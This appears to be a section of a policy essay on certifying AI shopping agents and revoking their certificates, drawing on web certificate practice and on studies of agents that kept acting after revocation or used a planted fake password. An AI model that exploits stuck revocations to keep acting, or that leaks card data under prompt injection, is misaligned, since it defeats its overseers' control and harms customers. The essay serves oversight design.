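Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a compressed file that covers all revoked certificates in the public logs and is small enough for every user. It uses two filters, which are compact tests of whether an item belongs to a set. The first filter recognises every revoked certificate but also flags some valid ones by mistake. Because the logs contain the valid certificates too, Mozilla can work out these mistakes in advance, and the second filter corrects them. Firefox runs the test on the user's device, so the check doesn't reveal which site the person is visiting, and an attacker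 can't block it at that moment.

Firefox updates its CRLite data every 12 hours, downloading an average of 300 kB a day, and the data covers all of the roughly four million revocations. Chrome's hand-picked list is twice as large and covers about 1 per cent of them. Firefox's median time to set up a secure connection also fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as CRLite took over most checks. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to stop using OCSP for ordinary certificates in Firefox 142.

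Website certificates are also getting shorter lives. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted, with none against, to reduce their maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. The maximum fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029, according to DigiCert. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made optional certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days, available to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, presents them as a way to depend less on revocation, which he calls unreliable.

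CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains that a certificate describes the facts at the time of signing, and the longer it lasts, the more likely those facts are to change. Revocation works only if somebody notices the change, the CA publishes it and the browser checks for it, whereas expiry only requires the browser to check the date. A six-day certificate is about as current as a seven-day-old OCSP response, and the browser doesn't have to request its status.

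The web still needs revocation, since six days is a long time to leave a stolen key in use. Certificate authorities must revoke some certificates within 24 hours. But short certificate lifetimes limit the damage when a browser doesn't learn of a revocation.

Certifiers of agents could avoid some of the web's difficulties. If they revoked 5,000 certificates at once, a list of 32-byte hashes would take up only 160 kB, and every shop could download it hourly. If a shop can't find out whether a certificate has been revoked, it can still accept Northgate's order for ten chairs and check again before shipping them, which a browser can't do. The second check protects the shop from a bad order but not the customer from a leak at the checkout.

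### Events that should void an agent's certificate

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists changes to the model or instructions, poisoned memory and detected prompt injections among the reasons to withdraw an agent's credentials. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk systems, includes serious incidents and evidence that turns out to be wrong among its reasons for withdrawal. For Northgate's agent, five kinds of event matter most.

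| Event | Who would probably know first | Who should have authority to act |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model's developer, then Northgate | Northgate stops using the certificate, and the certifier revokes it |
| Changed instructions or tools | Northgate, or the owner of a remote tool | The same |
| Newly found attack | A researcher or a thief | The certifier suspends affected certificates, and the root programme can order it to |
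| Incident, such as a leak | A card company, a customer or Northgate | The payment network blocks payments, and the certifier suspends the certificate |
| Discredited test | The evaluator's staff or a rival evaluator | The certifier revokes, or the root programme does if the certifier refuses |

The first person to learn of a change or problem often can't revoke the certificate. A model's developer may have no contract with Northgate's certifier, and an evaluator's employee can't withdraw a result alone. Northgate's contract should therefore require Northgate to report changes, and the certifier needs a public address where anyone can report a problem. The root programme needs its own power to block a certificate because an evaluator has a reason to defend a bad test.

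Only some changes should void the certificate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons, proposes that each agent's record include a machine-readable list of changes that void the record. Examples are a new type of action with more serious consequences, the removal of a critical safeguard, and a model change that could alter tested behaviour. Smaller changes might require only a partial retest or none.

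A small change can matter more than a large one. Northgate could rewrite a page of instructions about delivery times without affecting card data, but deleting the word "not" from the rule against sharing that data could let the agent share it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging a change by whether it affects the evidence or what the agent may do, even when the change comes from the agent's surroundings.

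Businesses may also want different renewal rules. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording agents' consent to data policies, lets the receiving party require renewal after any change to an agent or only after a new version. A bank could insist on the stricter rule, and a paper clip shop could accept the looser one.

A change to the agent doesn't affect Northgate's ownership of its key. If one certificate covered both Northgate's identity and the test result, adding a currency converter could leave Northgate without proof of identity. The two claims should therefore be in separate certificates with separate lifetimes.

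### When one flaw affects thousands of agents

Northgate probably rents its model from a developer that also supplies thousands of other companies. If 5,000 certified agents use that model and somebody discovers a paragraph that makes it reveal card numbers, all 5,000 certificates come into doubt on the same day. Repairing the model doesn't restore the certificates, because the evaluators haven't tested the repaired version. At an assumed $15,000 for each full test, retesting all the agents would cost $75 million.

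Shared software creates the same problem. Hsu and colleagues describe banks where thousands of employees build agents on one internal platform. In their scheme, each agent's record can rely on the platform's record, so a breach of the platform's limits voids the records of every agent built on it.

Many websites had to replace their certificates in April 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. The bug let strangers read parts of a server's memory, including private keys, usually without leaving a trace. By one estimate, up to 17 per cent of secure web servers were vulnerable. Their owners had to repair the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

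Most website owners were slow to replace and revoke their certificates after Heartbleed was announced. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues studied certificates from the million most popular web domains in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had left over 73 per cent of the vulnerable certificates unreplaced and over 87 per cent unrevoked. Most owners who got a new certificate left the old one valid. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, which suggests that they depended on people being at work. The certificate authorities were not the main cause of delay, since they had updated more than 95 per cent of their revocation lists within the previous day.

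Revocation was also expensive for those who did it. When Cloudflare replaced all the certificates it managed for customers, the revocation list of its main CA, GlobalSign, grew from about 22 KB to 4.7 MB. Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) estimates that distributing the longer list would have added $400,000 to GlobalSign's monthly bandwidth bill.

A mass revocation of agents' certificates would involve much less data but far more work, because each agent would need new tests.

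Evaluators could save time by first testing whether the attack works on each agent. If 300 attempts all fail, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that this attack succeeds less than about 1 per cent of the time in similar conditions. At 50 cents an attempt, this would cost $150 an agent, or $750,000 for all 5,000. Agents that receive only single-use payment tokens could keep that part of their certification. The others could work with lower spending limits until their full retests, though a lower limit wouldn't stop them leaking a card number. Agents that fail should stop handling card numbers.

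### What it costs to keep the evidence fresh

If short-lived certificates work for websites, certifiers might try them for agents. Supporting a claim that an agent's leak rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 test purchases, which would cost $15,000 at an assumed 50 cents each.

| Full retest | Cost per year | Cost per purchase at 1,000 purchases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | $60,000 | 16 cents |
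| Every 47 days | about $116,000 | 32 cents |
| Every six days | about $912,000 | $2.50 |

The six-day schedule would be affordable for an agent that makes a million purchases a day, at about a quarter of a cent per purchase, but a small developer probably couldn't afford it. The quarterly schedule, which AIUC-1 uses for its technical tests, costs much less.

Frequent retests also make a good agent more likely to fail by chance. Suppose an agent leaks in 1 purchase in 100,000, a tenth of the rate the certificate allows. It has about a 26 per cent chance of leaking at least once in 30,000 test purchases. If one leak means failure, it would fail about once a year on the quarterly schedule and about 16 times a year on the six-day one. As long as the agent and its test conditions stay the same, the evaluator should combine the results instead of judging each test separately.

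The certificate doesn't have to last as long as the evidence behind it. CAs already set separate limits for the two. By 2029, a website certificate will last at most 47 days, and the CA may rely on a check of the domain name up to 10 days old when it issues one. Northgate's certifier could issue a new six-day certificate every few days that repeats the October test result and its date. This would cost almost nothing. If the certifier learned of a serious problem, it could stop renewing, and even a shop that missed the revocation notice would reject the certificate within six days. But the test would still be from October, so the shop's software has to check the test's age separately.

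Certifiers could retest an agent when it changes rather than on a fixed schedule. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), which proposes certifying that agents use terms consistently, recommends more frequent checks for systems that change quickly. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter alternative in which a record lapses automatically after a set number of days unless somebody renews it with fresh information.

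A partial retest costs less than a full one but supports a weaker claim. If Northgate changes one tool, the evaluator might repeat 3,000 of the original 30,000 purchases for $1,500. With no leaks, those purchases alone support a leak rate below about 1 in 1,000, a bound ten times weaker than the original. The evaluator can keep the stronger claim only by assuming that the change didn't affect the results of the other 27,000 purchases. Partial retests of different versions can't be combined into a full test of any one version.

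Live monitoring uses real purchases, so it needs no test budget. Suppose an agent makes a million purchases a day and leaks customer data in 1 of every 10,000, and monitoring software detects half the leaks. The software would catch one about every half hour on average. At 1,000 purchases a day, the average wait would be 20 days. Monitoring can therefore give early warning about popular agents, but each warning comes after a customer's data has leaked. It also detects only the kinds of leak it was designed to recognise, and Northgate may control the logs. It is most useful for deciding when to suspend a certificate or order a retest, and provides only weak evidence that an agent is safe.

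### Revoking a certificate during a task

Suppose a shop checks Northgate's certificate at 14:00 and the certifier revokes it at 14:01, while the agent is still placing the order. The agent may already have sent commands to several services, each of which has a record that the agent was allowed to act.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what can go wrong. They studied permission to use tools, not certificates about behaviour, but both kinds of revocation depend on the news reaching everyone who acts on it. Their agents worked through gateways, which are programs that check an agent's permission before passing a command to a tool. They divide revocation into six stages:

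1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender puts a notice in its queue.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway confirms that it now blocks the agent.
6. An independent check finds that no forbidden action took place during a set period.

The main experiment used 16 cloud computers, including eight gateways. Two receivers each passed notices to four gateways. After revoking the agent's permission, Liu and colleagues sent 225 commands, each of which would create a file or a database entry if a gateway let it through. They counted the files and entries directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports.

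When the notices arrived normally, the gateways blocked all 225 commands. Liu and colleagues then cut the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the revocation looked successful to the sender. But all 112 commands assigned to that receiver's gateways went through. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a separately built set of computers. Once they restored the connection, the gateways blocked all commands again.

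The experiment shows that a sender can't conclude from a delivery receipt that an agent has stopped. It doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice, because about half the commands went through as a result of Liu and colleagues assigning about half to the gateways they cut off.

In another test, a live agent worked on ten file and database tasks and had its permission revoked after its first command. When the revocation notice reached the gateways, the agent attempted 31 more commands across all the runs, and every one failed. When the notice got stuck, the agent attempted 344 more, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. The agent used one fairly old model and completed very few tasks correctly, so the results are weak evidence about other agents.

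Checking the agent's status before every command would avoid relying on old permissions, but it brings back the choice between a soft and a hard fail. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues in which a fifth of notices failed to arrive, a hard fail also blocked a fifth of legitimate use. Northgate's certifier can't collect confirmations from every online shop, but it could collect them from a few large payment processors. If they block the agent, it can't pay, even at a shop that hasn't received the notice.

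Work that an agent has already handed off can continue after every gateway blocks the agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that makes a reservation with an outside service and leaves a message in a queue. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's access and sees its program close, but another program can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

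Zhu and Wang propose that each service block the old permission at the point where an action becomes final. In their tests, cancelling the task or revoking the permission centrally did not stop an action that was already scheduled, but adding this block did. If a service can't show whether any work remains, the operator has to record the outcome as unknown instead of assuming success. None of these steps reverses a purchase that has already gone through.

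Stopping everything at once may also be harmful. A customer could end up with a paid order and no delivery address. The payment processor should therefore block new payments but still allow refunds, and a person or a simple program should finish or cancel open orders. An agent suspected of leaking data shouldn't handle even open orders, but if an agent's certificate has merely expired during an order, the shop could reasonably let the agent finish it.

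### Appeals and notice

An automatic alarm can revoke a legitimate agent's access. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a security system that planted a fake password and cut off any agent that used it. In one run, three attacking agents lost access within a minute of receiving the fake password. In another, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the fake password, used it instead, and lost access too. Its choice was odd and perhaps worth investigating, but it was authorized to use the service.

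The certifier should be able to suspend Northgate's certificate immediately and investigate afterwards. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for agents, distinguishes restoring a suspended credential from issuing a new one. It also requires every change of status to come from an authorised party and to include a reason and a time, so Northgate would know what it was appealing against.

Under a reasonable rule, Northgate might receive the evidence within a day and a decision from someone outside the certifier within a week. If the evidence is an unpublished attack, the certifier could show it to Northgate in confidence. Northgate should also be able to appeal when the certifier refuses to renew a certificate. Otherwise, a certifier that issues six-day certificates could avoid the procedure by letting the current one expire and not renewing it.

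Shops need notice too, partly because Northgate may still have to pay for what its agent orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and doesn't know the company has withdrawn its authority. If Northgate cancels the agent's authority at noon and a shop that hasn't heard accepts an order at one, Northgate may owe the shop for that order. The certifier revokes the certificate and Northgate withdraws the authority, but Northgate can announce both through the same channels.

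The certifier should publish each revocation in the public log, and shops' software should subscribe to the updates. The notice should give the date the problem began as well as the date the certifier acted. If Northgate changed a tool on 10 November, earlier purchases may be unaffected, but if the evaluator invented the October test, nobody should ever have relied on the certificate. Past customers may then need to replace their cards. The certifier probably doesn't know who they are, but Northgate and the payment network do, so their contracts should require them to pass on the warning.
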